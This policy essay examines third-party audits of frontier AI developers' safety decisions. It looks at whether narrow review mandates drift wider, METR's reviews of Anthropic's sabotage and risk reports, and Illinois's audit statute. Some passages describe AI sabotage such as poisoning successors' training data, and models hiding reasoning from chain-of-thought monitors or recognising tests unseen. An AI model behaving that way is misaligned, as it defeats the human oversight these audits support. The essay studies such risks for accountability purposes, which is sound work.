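# Third-party audits of AI developers' safety decisions: whether narrow mandates widen, and what keeps them within limits

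## Kinds of review, and what it means for a mandate to drift

In a third-party audit of an AI developer's safety decisions, an outside organisation examines how the developer judged the risk that one of its models could contribute to a catastrophe, and what it did about that risk. Some developers have commissioned such reviews, and legislatures have begun to require them. The reviewer often gets a narrow question, such as whether the developer followed its own published rules. It is hard to tell so far whether reviewers keep to that question or end up judging the decision itself. No audit required by a frontier AI statute appears to have taken place yet, and in Illinois the duty to commission one begins only in January 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Reviewers of arbitration awards have worked under narrow mandates for decades, and lawyers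 have established terms for what such reviewers may and may not do.

### Developers, frameworks and audits

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, but definitions of the frontier differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a "large" frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the preceding year (unofficial full text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Illinois closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the California and New York laws (law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety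 Law*, 2026).

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its models. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if it could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Twelve companies had published a framework by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025).

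*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the two stages most frameworks follow. The developer first tests whether a model crosses a capability threshold, for instance whether it could substantially help someone build a weapon. If it does, the developer applies safeguards and then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. These judgements and the decision to release the model are all safety decisions.

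Outsiders can evaluate a developer's models or audit the developer itself. A model evaluation measures something about the model, such as the share of hacking tasks it completes. An audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, is a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and its purpose is to provide assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Assurance here means a conclusion given with a stated level of confidence. For example, if an evaluator reports that a model scored 18%, an auditor can report whether the developer ran the test it had promised, recorded the score accurately and then did what its rules required for that score. An audit may contain an evaluation, but the auditor also needs criteria to compare the result with, and access to records that aren't needed to evaluate the model alone.

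At the end of 2025, outside scrutiny was still mostly evaluation. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) list security certificates and tests of particular capabilities by specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. They find little evidence of outside assurance that developers comply with their frameworks.

Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether the developer followed its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework, and the way the developer carries it out, is good enough for the risk. They prefer "review" for checks against a company's own voluntary rules and keep "audit" for legal duties and more formal work. "Reviewer" here means whoever does either.

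### Arbitration, and decisions that stay final when they are wrong

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to have one or more private arbitrators decide it instead of a court, and to accept their final decision, called the award. A party that loses in an ordinary court can usually appeal, and the higher court can correct errors of law or fact and replace the decision. Arbitration commonly offers only annulment, which national courts tend to call setting aside or vacatur. *Post-Award Remedies and Procedures* (Wang, 2003), a United Nations training module, explains the difference for ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between foreign investors and states. An ICSID annulment committee can annul an award on a few listed grounds, but it cannot amend the award or write its own. It reviews whether the process was legitimate, not whether the result was right. If it annuls the award,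 the parties may start again before a new tribunal.

When two sides agree in advance to a decision that nobody can correct, they accept the risk of error in exchange for an end to the dispute. At the time of signing, neither knows which of them a mistake will favour. Both know that appeals are expensive and take years, and that appeal judges can be wrong too. An investor may also prefer a fallible tribunal to the courts of the state it is suing, and the state may feel the same about the investor's courts.

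A developer's safety decision resembles an arbitration award in that someone else has already decided, and the reviewer may fault the decision only on certain grounds. The case for finality is weaker for safety decisions, because most of the people a dangerous model could harm never agreed to live with mistakes, as both parties to an arbitration did. The argument for narrow AI audits therefore has to rest on other reasons, such as the reviewer's limited expertise, the need to protect the developer's secrets, or the need to keep one party clearly responsible for the decision.

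### Four standards of review

Courts have long distinguished between more and less intrusive kinds of review of public bodies' decisions, though the names vary by country. Four kinds are enough for most purposes. From least to most intrusive, the reviewer can ask whether the decision-maker followed the prescribed steps, gave adequate reasons, made a reasonable decision, or made the correct one.

An invented example shows how much these differ. A developer's framework requires it to test every model for dangerous hacking ability within the 30 days before release, get a senior officer's sign-off, and record its reasons in writing. A score of 20% or more triggers stronger safeguards. The developer tests a new model 33 days before release and gets 18%. The officer signs off, and the developer records its reasons and releases the model with ordinary safeguards. An outside reviewer then repeats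 the test with better prompting (instructions that draw out more of what the model can do) and gets 23%.

**Were the steps taken?** The only fault the reviewer reports is that the test was run three days too early. The sign-off and the written reasons are on file, and 18 is less than 20. The 23% is irrelevant to this review because the framework called for a test and the developer ran one. If the framework had called for testing "with the best available prompting", the 23% would be evidence that the developer had skipped a step, and even this narrowest kind of review could consider it. The reach of a review therefore depends on the developer's framework as well as on the reviewer's instructions.

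**Were adequate reasons given?** The reviewer may now read the written reasons and ask whether they explain the decision. If they only compare 18 with 20, the reviewer can object that they do not explain why a test from 33 days earlier still applied to the released model, or why a margin of two points was enough. It cannot answer those questions itself. If the reasons discuss the margin but do so badly, a reviewer who applies this standard strictly has to accept them. That is uncomfortable, and the word "adequate" does not clearly separate reasons that address a point from reasons that persuade the reader.

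**Was the decision reasonable?** The reviewer asks whether a competent developer could have made this decision with what it knew, or ought to have known, at the time. The 23% result is evidence, but it isn't decisive. The Frontier Model Forum warns that repeating a test may show that a model is surprisingly sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and says results near a threshold are especially worth repeating. A developer that knew this and still relied on a single run at 18% would struggle to show that its decision was reasonable. But if the better prompting technique became known only after release, the developer acted reasonably, and the reviewer must say so even though the model was probably above the threshold all along.

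**Was it correct?** The reviewer may replace the developer's answer with its own, for example by finding that the model was above the threshold and should have had stronger safeguards. How careful the developer was no longer matters, but the reviewer must also defend its own number. If the test has 100 tasks and each is an independent trial, the standard error of a score near 20% is about four percentage points, so chance could easily explain a gap between 18% and 23%. With 1,000 tasks, chance would be a poor explanation for the same gap.

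Checking which steps were taken is procedural review. Checking whether the decision was reasonable or correct is substantive review, also called merits review. Review of reasons falls between the two, because the duty to give reasons is procedural, but judging whether the reasons are adequate requires considering the decision they support. All four standards, as the example applies them, take the 20% threshold as given. Asking whether 20% is itself too lax is adequacy review, which is wider still.

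### Drift

A mandate is the text that sets a reviewer's questions, powers, access and form of report. A ground is a stated reason for which the reviewer may fault a decision. Drift occurs when a review becomes wider than its mandate allows, though those who set the mandate never decided to widen it.

If the mandate in the invented example covers only the prescribed steps, a reviewer drifts by concluding in its report that the developer released a dangerous model. If the developer had agreed beforehand to add a repeat test and a judgement on the result, the same conclusion would come from an authorised widening. Under-reach is the opposite failing, where a reviewer does less than its mandate allows or requires, for example by taking the developer's word for the date of the test. One report can contain both drift and under-reach.

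Drift can begin with the choice of method, well before anyone drafts a conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum separates confirmation, in which an outsider checks the developer's own assessment, from what it calls robustness assessment, in which the outsider applies methods of its own choosing. The reviewer got 23% only because it chose a different method. With a mandate to confirm, it could have rerun the developer's prompts and would probably have got something near 18%.

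Drift is not always bad. A reviewer who knows about the 23% result but signs a clean report on the paperwork has done what the mandate required, yet most readers would feel cheated if they found out. Brundage and colleagues borrow the accountants' term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the auditor's more limited mandate. That gap is a constant temptation to exceed the mandate. But nobody gave the reviewer criteria for the wider question or checked that it was competent to answer it. A developer that opened its files for a limited purpose may also open fewer next time if the reviewer goes beyond that purpose.

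Some mandates set so few limits that an auditor can hardly drift beyond them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope of their work as issues emerge. A reviewer with that freedom who moves on from checking dates to repeating tests is still within its mandate. But a developer, or a reader of the report, cannot tell in advance which questions the audit will answer.

A review can drift by at least three routes.

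In *rereading a ground*, the reviewer finds more in the mandate although its words have not changed. In the example, the reviewer might hold that a "test" must be able to reveal the model's full ability, so the run at 18% was not a test. Safety frameworks leave plenty of room for this. Homewood and colleagues point out that key commitments may be subjective or open to interpretation, and that somebody may have to turn them into checkable requirements before a reviewer can measure anything. All reviewers have to interpret their mandates, and interpretation becomes drift only when it lets in a question that the mandate kept out. A well-known possible example comes from ICSID, whose committees may annul an award if the tribunal failed to apply the proper law, but not if it applied that law wrongly. Wang recounts that in *Klöckner v. Cameroon* (1985), the committee found a failure to apply the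 law because the award relied on a broad principle without citing legislation, judgments or scholarship for it. Later committees were less strict.

A reviewer may also *use a procedural ground to reach the merits*. The ground keeps its ordinary meaning and the breach may be real, but how seriously the reviewer treats the breach depends on their opinion of the decision. Being three days late or early is trivial if the model is harmless, but a reviewer who has seen the 23% may well call it a material deviation. Illinois's auditors will have to apply the word "material", according to Morrison Foerster. A reviewer's opinion of the merits can also save a decision. In Wang's account, the annulment committee in *Amco v. Indonesia* (1986) supplied missing reasons for a result that was correct in substance, which it could hardly have done without a view of the merits.

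*Commenting on the merits without ruling on them.* The reviewer finds that the developer complied, apart from the three days, and adds that its own test produced 23%. The remark has no formal effect. Lawyers call such passages in a judgment obiter dicta, things said by the way. A newspaper, an insurer or a regulator will probably remember the 23% and forget the finding. Whether the remark is drift depends on the mandate. Many auditors are instructed to make recommendations, and such a remark may be well within those instructions.

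The most direct way to detect drift is to compare the mandate with the report and check which ground in the mandate supports each criticism. A criticism that no ground supports is either drift or a permitted comment. This comparison requires both texts, and developers may not publish them. The disclosure options that Homewood and colleagues consider range from a detailed report to no disclosure. The method also detects some of the three routes to drift more easily than others. A reviewer who reinterprets a ground will usually have to explain the new reading, and comments are visible in the report. But when a reviewer's view of the merits decides whether a breach counts as material, the report may look normal, and the drift can be detected only by comparing it with how other reports treated similar breaches.

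Where there are many cases, the success rate of challenges over time offers a second kind of evidence. If committees annul a growing share of challenged awards while the grounds stay the same, they may be reading the grounds more widely. But the awards may also have got worse, or losing parties may have become more selective about what they challenge. A flat rate does not rule out a wider reading either, because wider grounds attract weaker challenges, whose failures can offset the extra successes. When cases are few, the rate can also change by chance, as it easily could from two annulments in ten cases to four in ten. Success rates will be less useful for AI audits for years, because there are few frontier developers and an annual report with findings of varying weight does not sort neatly into wins and losses. Most of the evidence will have to come from the texts.

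## Anthropic's outside reviewers, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets its outside reviewers' questions in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023 and has gone through nine versions. These rules are public, as are several of the reviewers' reports, so readers can check whether the reviewers' mandate has drifted. Version 2 provided for one outside review, of procedure only. Version 3 added another, in which outsiders judge the substance of Anthropic's risk assessments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has published several reviews of this second kind. At first glance, a narrow mandate seems to have widened.

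### The review clauses

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company would commission a third party about once a year to assess whether it had kept to the policy's "main procedural commitments". The review would "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic would also run such reviews itself, more often. These provisions probably date from version 2.0 of October 2024, because Anthropic's change log lists no changes to them in the two updates that followed.

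The wording is clear about exclusions but vague about what is covered. Anthropic did not list the main procedural commitments and expected to keep revising any such list, because nobody had yet reviewed a policy of this kind. According to a footnote, Anthropic will resolve unintentional ambiguities in the policy by following the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. A reviewer who accepted those interpretations could hardly widen the mandate by reinterpreting its terms, because the company under review would decide what they meant. But the same reviewer would struggle to report a breach wherever the officer had interpreted the text leniently.

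Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept the procedural clause almost word for word but changed much of what surrounded it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version tied capability levels to required safeguards, and that Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. For future models, version 3.0 replaced the lists of required controls with an expectation that developers make a strong argument for safety. An outsider who could have checked the controls item by item would now have to judge the quality of the argument. Anthropic acknowledged that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment. Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports and external review of them. Anthropic committed to publishing the reports every three to six months, with its evidence, safeguards and reasons for thinking that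 the benefits justify the risks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to have still been the latest version in early November. It provides for two outside reviews on very different terms.

| | Procedural compliance review | External review of Risk Reports |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | The calendar, about once a year | A Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, or a request from the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
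| Questions | Did Anthropic keep to the policy's main procedural commitments? | Is the information sufficient, and is the reasoning strong? Does the reviewer disagree with any key claim? What would reduce the risk further? Are the redactions justified, and do they matter to any disagreement? |
| Who selects the reviewer | Anthropic | Anthropic, after consulting its Board and with the Trust's approval |
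| Access | Not specified | The report, with redactions only for legal reasons |
| Publication | No promise | A public written report, though the Trust may ask for a private review |

Whether an external review is compulsory depends on whether a model counts as "highly capable". Under version 3.4, a model has this status if Anthropic concludes that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model also has this status if three conditions hold: AI progress has doubled in speed or Anthropic expects it to, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and further acceleration seems likely. In July Anthropic added that a steady or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Changing this threshold also changes when external review is required, whether or not anyone intended that effect.

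Redactions are significant if someone who reads only the public version cannot meaningfully assess whether to agree with it. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the Board or the Trust can each declare redactions significant. But the review is compulsory only if the model is also highly capable, and Anthropic itself decides whether it is.

The Trust can get round this. It is an oversight body that can appoint a majority of Anthropic's board, and its members include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Under version 3.0, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust about reviewers. Since version 3.2 of April 2026, the Trust has had to approve them, and it can request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, regardless of what the models can do or how light the redactions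 are. It had not requested one for the August 2026 report, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Anthropic's policy requires external reviewers to know how evaluations can mislead and to have reasons to be candid. It rules out teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Neither the organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers and their superiors may have no close personal relationships there. The policy sets no such criteria for the procedural reviewer. METR is not a complete outsider, since Anthropic wrote the policy in the spirit of a framework that METR had introduced.

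An external reviewer comments on a risk assessment, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about it. The reviewer has wider grounds for criticism than an ICSID annulment committee has for annulling an award. Anthropic may have been willing to allow such wide grounds because the reviewer, unlike the committee, cannot overturn a decision.

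### October 2025: the sabotage pilot

METR published its first full review of an Anthropic risk report on 28 October 2025, while version 2.2 was still in force. Anthropic had argued in a pilot report that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means that a model acts on its own and against its developer's intentions in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning the training data of its successors.

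According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic asked for public commentary on the substance of this argument and on whether its planned redactions were appropriate. METR's mandate therefore included the substance from the start, and its review was not the procedural one that the policy promised.

A small METR team began work on 20 August with the unredacted draft. Anthropic also provided a critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 did not reach an autonomy threshold. METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment would rely on, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability, and asked the company to confirm each one. To test Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not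 seen those answers. Anthropic agreed, but METR managed to interview only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the checklist.

Anthropic revised sections of its report after METR asked a follow-up question that a procedural reviewer would have had little reason to ask. The question concerned training pressure on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to leave it out, and people who monitor the reasoning will see less. Anthropic first indicated that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

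Although METR had a wide mandate, it relied mostly on Anthropic's evidence. It considered testing the company's monitoring systems with a dataset of its own, but concluded after talking to Anthropic's researchers that it would probably learn little from the result. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, the review was closer to confirmation than to robustness assessment, even though the questions were substantive.

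For each major claim, METR rated the adequacy of the information and the rigour of the analysis as sufficient, or as having non-critical or critical issues, and then said whether it agreed. It agreed with the main conclusion but found non-critical issues with both the information and the analysis behind it. It also agreed that each of nine routes to sabotage contributed little risk. For two of them, sabotage of safety research and poisoning of training data, it said Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of the actions a model would need to take.

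METR only "mostly" agreed with the broader claims that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR thought a model might learn to pursue a bad goal, or to recognise a test, without putting the thought into words. In that case, the written reasoning and Anthropic's alignment tests would be less reassuring than the company claimed. METR still considered the risk low because Opus 4's abilities were limited and earlier models had given no cause for alarm.

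Here METR found a gap in Anthropic's reasons and partly filled it with its own knowledge, much as the *Amco* committee supplied missing reasons for an award. METR's definition of agreement allowed this because it included evidence in the report "or from other sources".

The rating scale also makes questions that look narrower depend on the merits. An issue is critical only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion, so whether a weak argument is rated critical could depend on whether METR believes the conclusion for other reasons. The scale is acceptable when the reviewer's mandate includes the conclusion, as METR's did, but it would not suit a procedural review.

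Anthropic asked METR to assess the redactions' scope, their justification, the balance between the company's interests and transparency, and whether they affected METR's disagreements. METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable on balance. It recommended that Anthropic summarise some redacted information about how much more capable Opus 4 was than earlier models, and Anthropic added some detail. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the effective computing power behind each model or publish the answers to its checklist.

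Most of METR's review fits the request, except for the recommendations, which included filtering discussions of scheming strategies out of the training data. Strictly read, a request for comments on an argument does not include advice on how to train models. But METR offered the advice as comment, and Anthropic had already suggested steps for future models in line with another of METR's proposals. If this widened METR's mandate, it did so only slightly, and nobody seems to have objected.

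Both documents changed during the review. An earlier version of METR's document listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic fixed problems that METR had raised. Readers can see the earlier counts but not the earlier text. Anthropic also reviewed METR's document before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement. METR understood that this check was meant to prevent leaks of confidential information, and it reports that Anthropic made no modifications.

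### March and May 2026: reviewing the same report twice

Anthropic published a sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its policy at the time required a written case about misalignment once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) stated that Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company liked. It had therefore promised to write sabotage reports for all clearly more capable models, whether or not they reached the threshold. It released the Opus 4.6 report two weeks before version 3.0 of the policy took effect, so the new review clause did not yet apply.

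METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the report's 11 February version, which METR again reviewed in unredacted form along with other materials. It addresses the same topics as the October review: the redactions, the adequacy of the information, and the rigour of the analysis. Version 3.0 had already listed those topics as the external reviewer's questions when the review appeared on 12 March.

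As in October, Anthropic revised the report while METR was reviewing it, perhaps in response to METR's comments. This time METR published two reviews, one of the February version and one of a version it received on 3 March. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version in substance, and promised a further review if later changes affected its opinions. Each review has an appendix on how the two differ. On information, METR found for both versions that the evidence was generally clear, though more analysis would have helped in places.

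Publishing both reviews addresses a weakness of the October process. If a developer corrects every fault its reviewer finds and the reviewer then publishes only a final opinion, that opinion will be favourable, and readers will learn little about how well the developer judges risk without help. The reviewer also assesses a text it helped improve. Neither problem arises with an ICSID committee, which cannot amend an award.

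METR used the same arrangement in May to review a section of the first Risk Report under version 3.0. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research in any field. Anthropic shared further non-public materials, and METR also drew on confidential information from an earlier review. METR published an original review and an updated one, and recommended that readers use the original, which assessed the report as METR had first received it (METR, 2026).

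The result was much less favourable than in October. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) takes account of the changes METR expected Anthropic to make, but METR does not think Anthropic's report adequately supports its conclusion. This finding concerns Anthropic's reasons and does not by itself mean that METR thought the models dangerous.

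The finding falls within the reviewer's remit under version 3.0, which made the strength of the reasoning one of the reviewer's questions. Anthropic seems not to have been obliged to invite the review, since one was compulsory only for a highly capable model and Anthropic had just concluded that Opus 4.6 fell short of a lower threshold. METR published its review on 8 May, more than two months after the month in the report's title. Even if METR had received the report in February, Anthropic would have broken no promise, because the 30 days mentioned in version 3.0 were a deadline only for asking for commentary. A procedural reviewer would routinely have to make distinctions like this.

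METR had reviewed only one section of the report. In July, version 3.4 allowed different reviewers to take different sections, provided that every part had at least one reviewer. But a reviewer who sees only one section may be unable to assess the overall risk.

### Reviews of the August 2026 report

METR's later reviews differ more in the terms METR worked under than in the questions it examined. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August 2026 report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR adjusted some wording and method after comments from Anthropic but changed none of its conclusions.

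The veto seems to conflict with version 3.4, under which external reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like. Most likely, this was a voluntary review outside the compulsory process, so the parties could agree on other terms. Even an unused veto matters, because readers cannot know whether Anthropic blocked other reviews. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future because Anthropic had just announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it would give a METR team employee-like access.

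Two weeks later METR, which had far greater access, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR was giving its own answer on a safety decision, but the comment was within the policy's terms. The policy requires Anthropic's Risk Reports to discuss whether its models have crossed the relevant thresholds, and it requires an external reviewer to say where it disagrees with a key claim.

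Outsiders cannot easily check how METR reached its view. Alongside the review, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and it includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR had secured the right to reveal whether Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. In a reply reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers to speed up.

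Ajeya Cotra of METR was more definite than the review. She wrote that the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold looked already crossed, in a comment that thezvi reproduced in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's view does not bind Anthropic, so it does not trigger an external review. If Anthropic came to the same conclusion, its models would count as highly capable, and a Risk Report on them with significant redactions would need a full external review. McCandlish promised an Anthropic report on where the company stands against its policy.

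### Drift or authorised widening

Anthropic itself decided to extend its outside reviews from procedure to substance, so the widening was authorised. In 2025 it asked METR to review the substance of its argument. In February 2026 it wrote such reviews into its policy, which can change only with its Board's approval and in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic kept the policy's procedural clause and added a second, wider one, so it widened its outside review as a whole rather than the procedural mandate. METR never held that mandate and so cannot have drifted from it. METR also asked substantive questions of other developers for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies.

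One weakness of this conclusion is that, for October 2025, it depends on METR's account of what Anthropic asked, because the agreement between them appears to be unpublished. A comparison also needs the policy text that was in force at the time, because in both cases the practice came before the written policy. METR's October 2025 review had the same four headings that Anthropic put into its policy the following February, and METR reviewed a single section two months before the policy mentioned that possibility. Anyone who compared the reviews only with version 3.4 would find a close match and might miss this order. The order does not change the conclusion, because Anthropic had agreed to each practice before writing it down.

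Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. A reviewer has little reason to interpret a mandate beyond its wording when those who set it want a wider review and can rewrite the text within weeks. The METR reviews are therefore poor evidence on whether narrow mandates stay narrow under pressure. The procedural review would be a better test, because its mandate excludes the substance of Anthropic's decisions.

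Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of any such review. Its log of policy updates lists none through May 2026, although the first was due around the end of 2025 if the clause dates from October 2024. Anthropic may have commissioned one privately, since the clause does not require it to publish the result. Homewood and colleagues have since proposed ways to carry out such reviews.

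The closest public example is a check Anthropic ran on itself in 2024. Anthropic found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and had replaced some placeholder test tasks without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one field the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy mentioned. These were all departures from prescribed steps, but Anthropic also judged that each posed minimal risk and that the three-day delay had produced better evaluations. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

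That judgement may well be right, but it is a judgement on the merits. It also made a series of breaches look like a reason to relax the rule. An outside procedural reviewer who had to say which breaches mattered would have been tempted to see them the same way.

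## What the first audit statutes ask auditors to decide

Anthropic had to decide which of its own breaches mattered when it checked its compliance in 2024. Illinois will give that decision to outside auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already imposed transparency and reporting duties on large developers, but Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). They add that the Trump administration strongly opposed any state laws regulating AI developers. Illinois legislators still backed the bill by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

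Since then California has passed two laws on AI auditors, and a bill in Congress would create two kinds of federal review. The reviewers' tasks range from checking whether a developer followed its own rules to weighing a model's benefits against the chance of a catastrophe.

### The Illinois audit, clause by clause

Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year for an audit "of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The duty begins in January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The auditor is limited to checking compliance, but Section 10 covers more than the developer's safety framework. It also governs the reports developers publish when they release a model, their regular summaries of risks from internal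 use, and false statements about risk. The audit clause is itself part of Section 10, so in principle an auditor should also check whether the developer was entitled to hire that auditor.

In Illinois, the duty to write and follow a framework begins on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor. The audit clause sets no period for an audit to cover, so the first auditors may have only a few weeks or months of conduct under the state's framework rules to review.

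The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" and list any "material deviations", but the Act defines neither phrase. Counting the requirements the developer met would treat a missing test and a test run three days early as equally serious, so to rank them the auditor has to consider what each step was supposed to prevent. The auditor can do this without judging the merits of the developer's decision. In the invented example of the developer that tested its model 33 days before release instead of 30, the auditor could call the breach minor because models rarely change much in three days, but calling it minor because this model turned out to be harmless would be a judgement on the merits.

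The report must also explain each deviation "and its rationale". This most naturally means that the auditor reports the developer's reasons, perhaps with evidence of whether it held them at the time. If a developer skipped a test because it considered the test uninformative, the auditor can record that without agreeing. The Act neither requires nor forbids the auditor to judge the rationale, though it would be strange to report an obviously bad reason without comment.

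Recommendations are limited more tightly, to how the developer can improve its policies and processes "for ensuring compliance". An auditor may therefore recommend a calendar that prevents early testing, but not stronger safeguards. METR advised Anthropic to filter discussions of scheming out of its training data. That advice would not belong in an Illinois report unless the developer's framework had promised something similar.

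The phrase that most clearly calls for judgement is the "detailed assessment" of internal controls, which are a developer's arrangements for making sure its staff follow the rules. The assessment must cover the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible. An auditor can look up who the responsible officer is, but to find out whether that person has real power, it must ask whether they could have stopped a release, and perhaps whether they ever did. If the senior officer in the invented example signed off on the model two minutes after the test results arrived, the auditor has reason to doubt the control, even if it has no opinion about the model. The auditor is then judging the quality of the organisation, not of the safety decision.

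The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The phrase comes from financial auditing, and frontier AI appears to have no equivalent standards. The auditor also needs demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Such expertise would help an auditor judge safeguards, but it would also help an auditor check whether a logged test is the one the framework called for. The requirement is therefore weak evidence that the legislature wanted a review of substance. The Act also does not expressly require any of these experts to work on the audit.

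Limited access may constrain the auditor more than the wording of the questions it must answer. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. But the clause mentions only materials, while a very similar clause in the federal bill also mentions personnel and systems. An Illinois auditor who wanted to interview employees, as METR did at Anthropic, or to repeat a test on the model would have to argue that auditing standards imply that right. Under this clause, the reviewer who got 23% with better prompting might not have been able to rerun the test. The developer may also insist on review at its own premises and restrict copying and note-taking. The legislature evidently expected auditors to keep some notes, because another section exempts their notes and work papers from freedom-of-information requests if the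 state obtains them.

The developer selects and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. But the audit clause does not require auditors to hold a licence. It also does not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor the following year, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to do less than the mandate requires.

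Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, and it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy, and the Act does not entitle them to a fuller one on request. They may therefore never see the auditor's explanation of why a deviation was material, which would make it harder for them to detect drift by comparing how auditors treat similar breaches.

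An unfavourable audit has no automatic consequences. Under section 25 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate passed, only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. LegiScan lists no House amendments that could have changed this. A developer violates the act if it fails to obtain an audit or to follow its own framework. The auditor's report could be evidence of a violation, but the Attorney General would have to prove the violation in court.

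### Testing a promise to review adequacy

A developer's framework must describe how the developer approaches "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations" (safeguards) when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer must implement and comply with the framework, and the auditor must report on its compliance. Whether the auditor can do this without judging the safeguards depends on how one reads the clause.

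On a narrow reading, the developer judges adequacy. The auditor confirms that the framework describes a review, that the review took place before the decision, and that the right people carried it out with the evidence the framework called for. A developer that did all this would still have complied if it wrongly concluded that its safeguards were adequate. The next item in the same list supports this reading, because it requires the framework to cover the use of third parties to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations". The legislature could have used similar words in the audit clause to require an outside review of substance, but it did not. The required contents of the audit report do not mention adequacy either.

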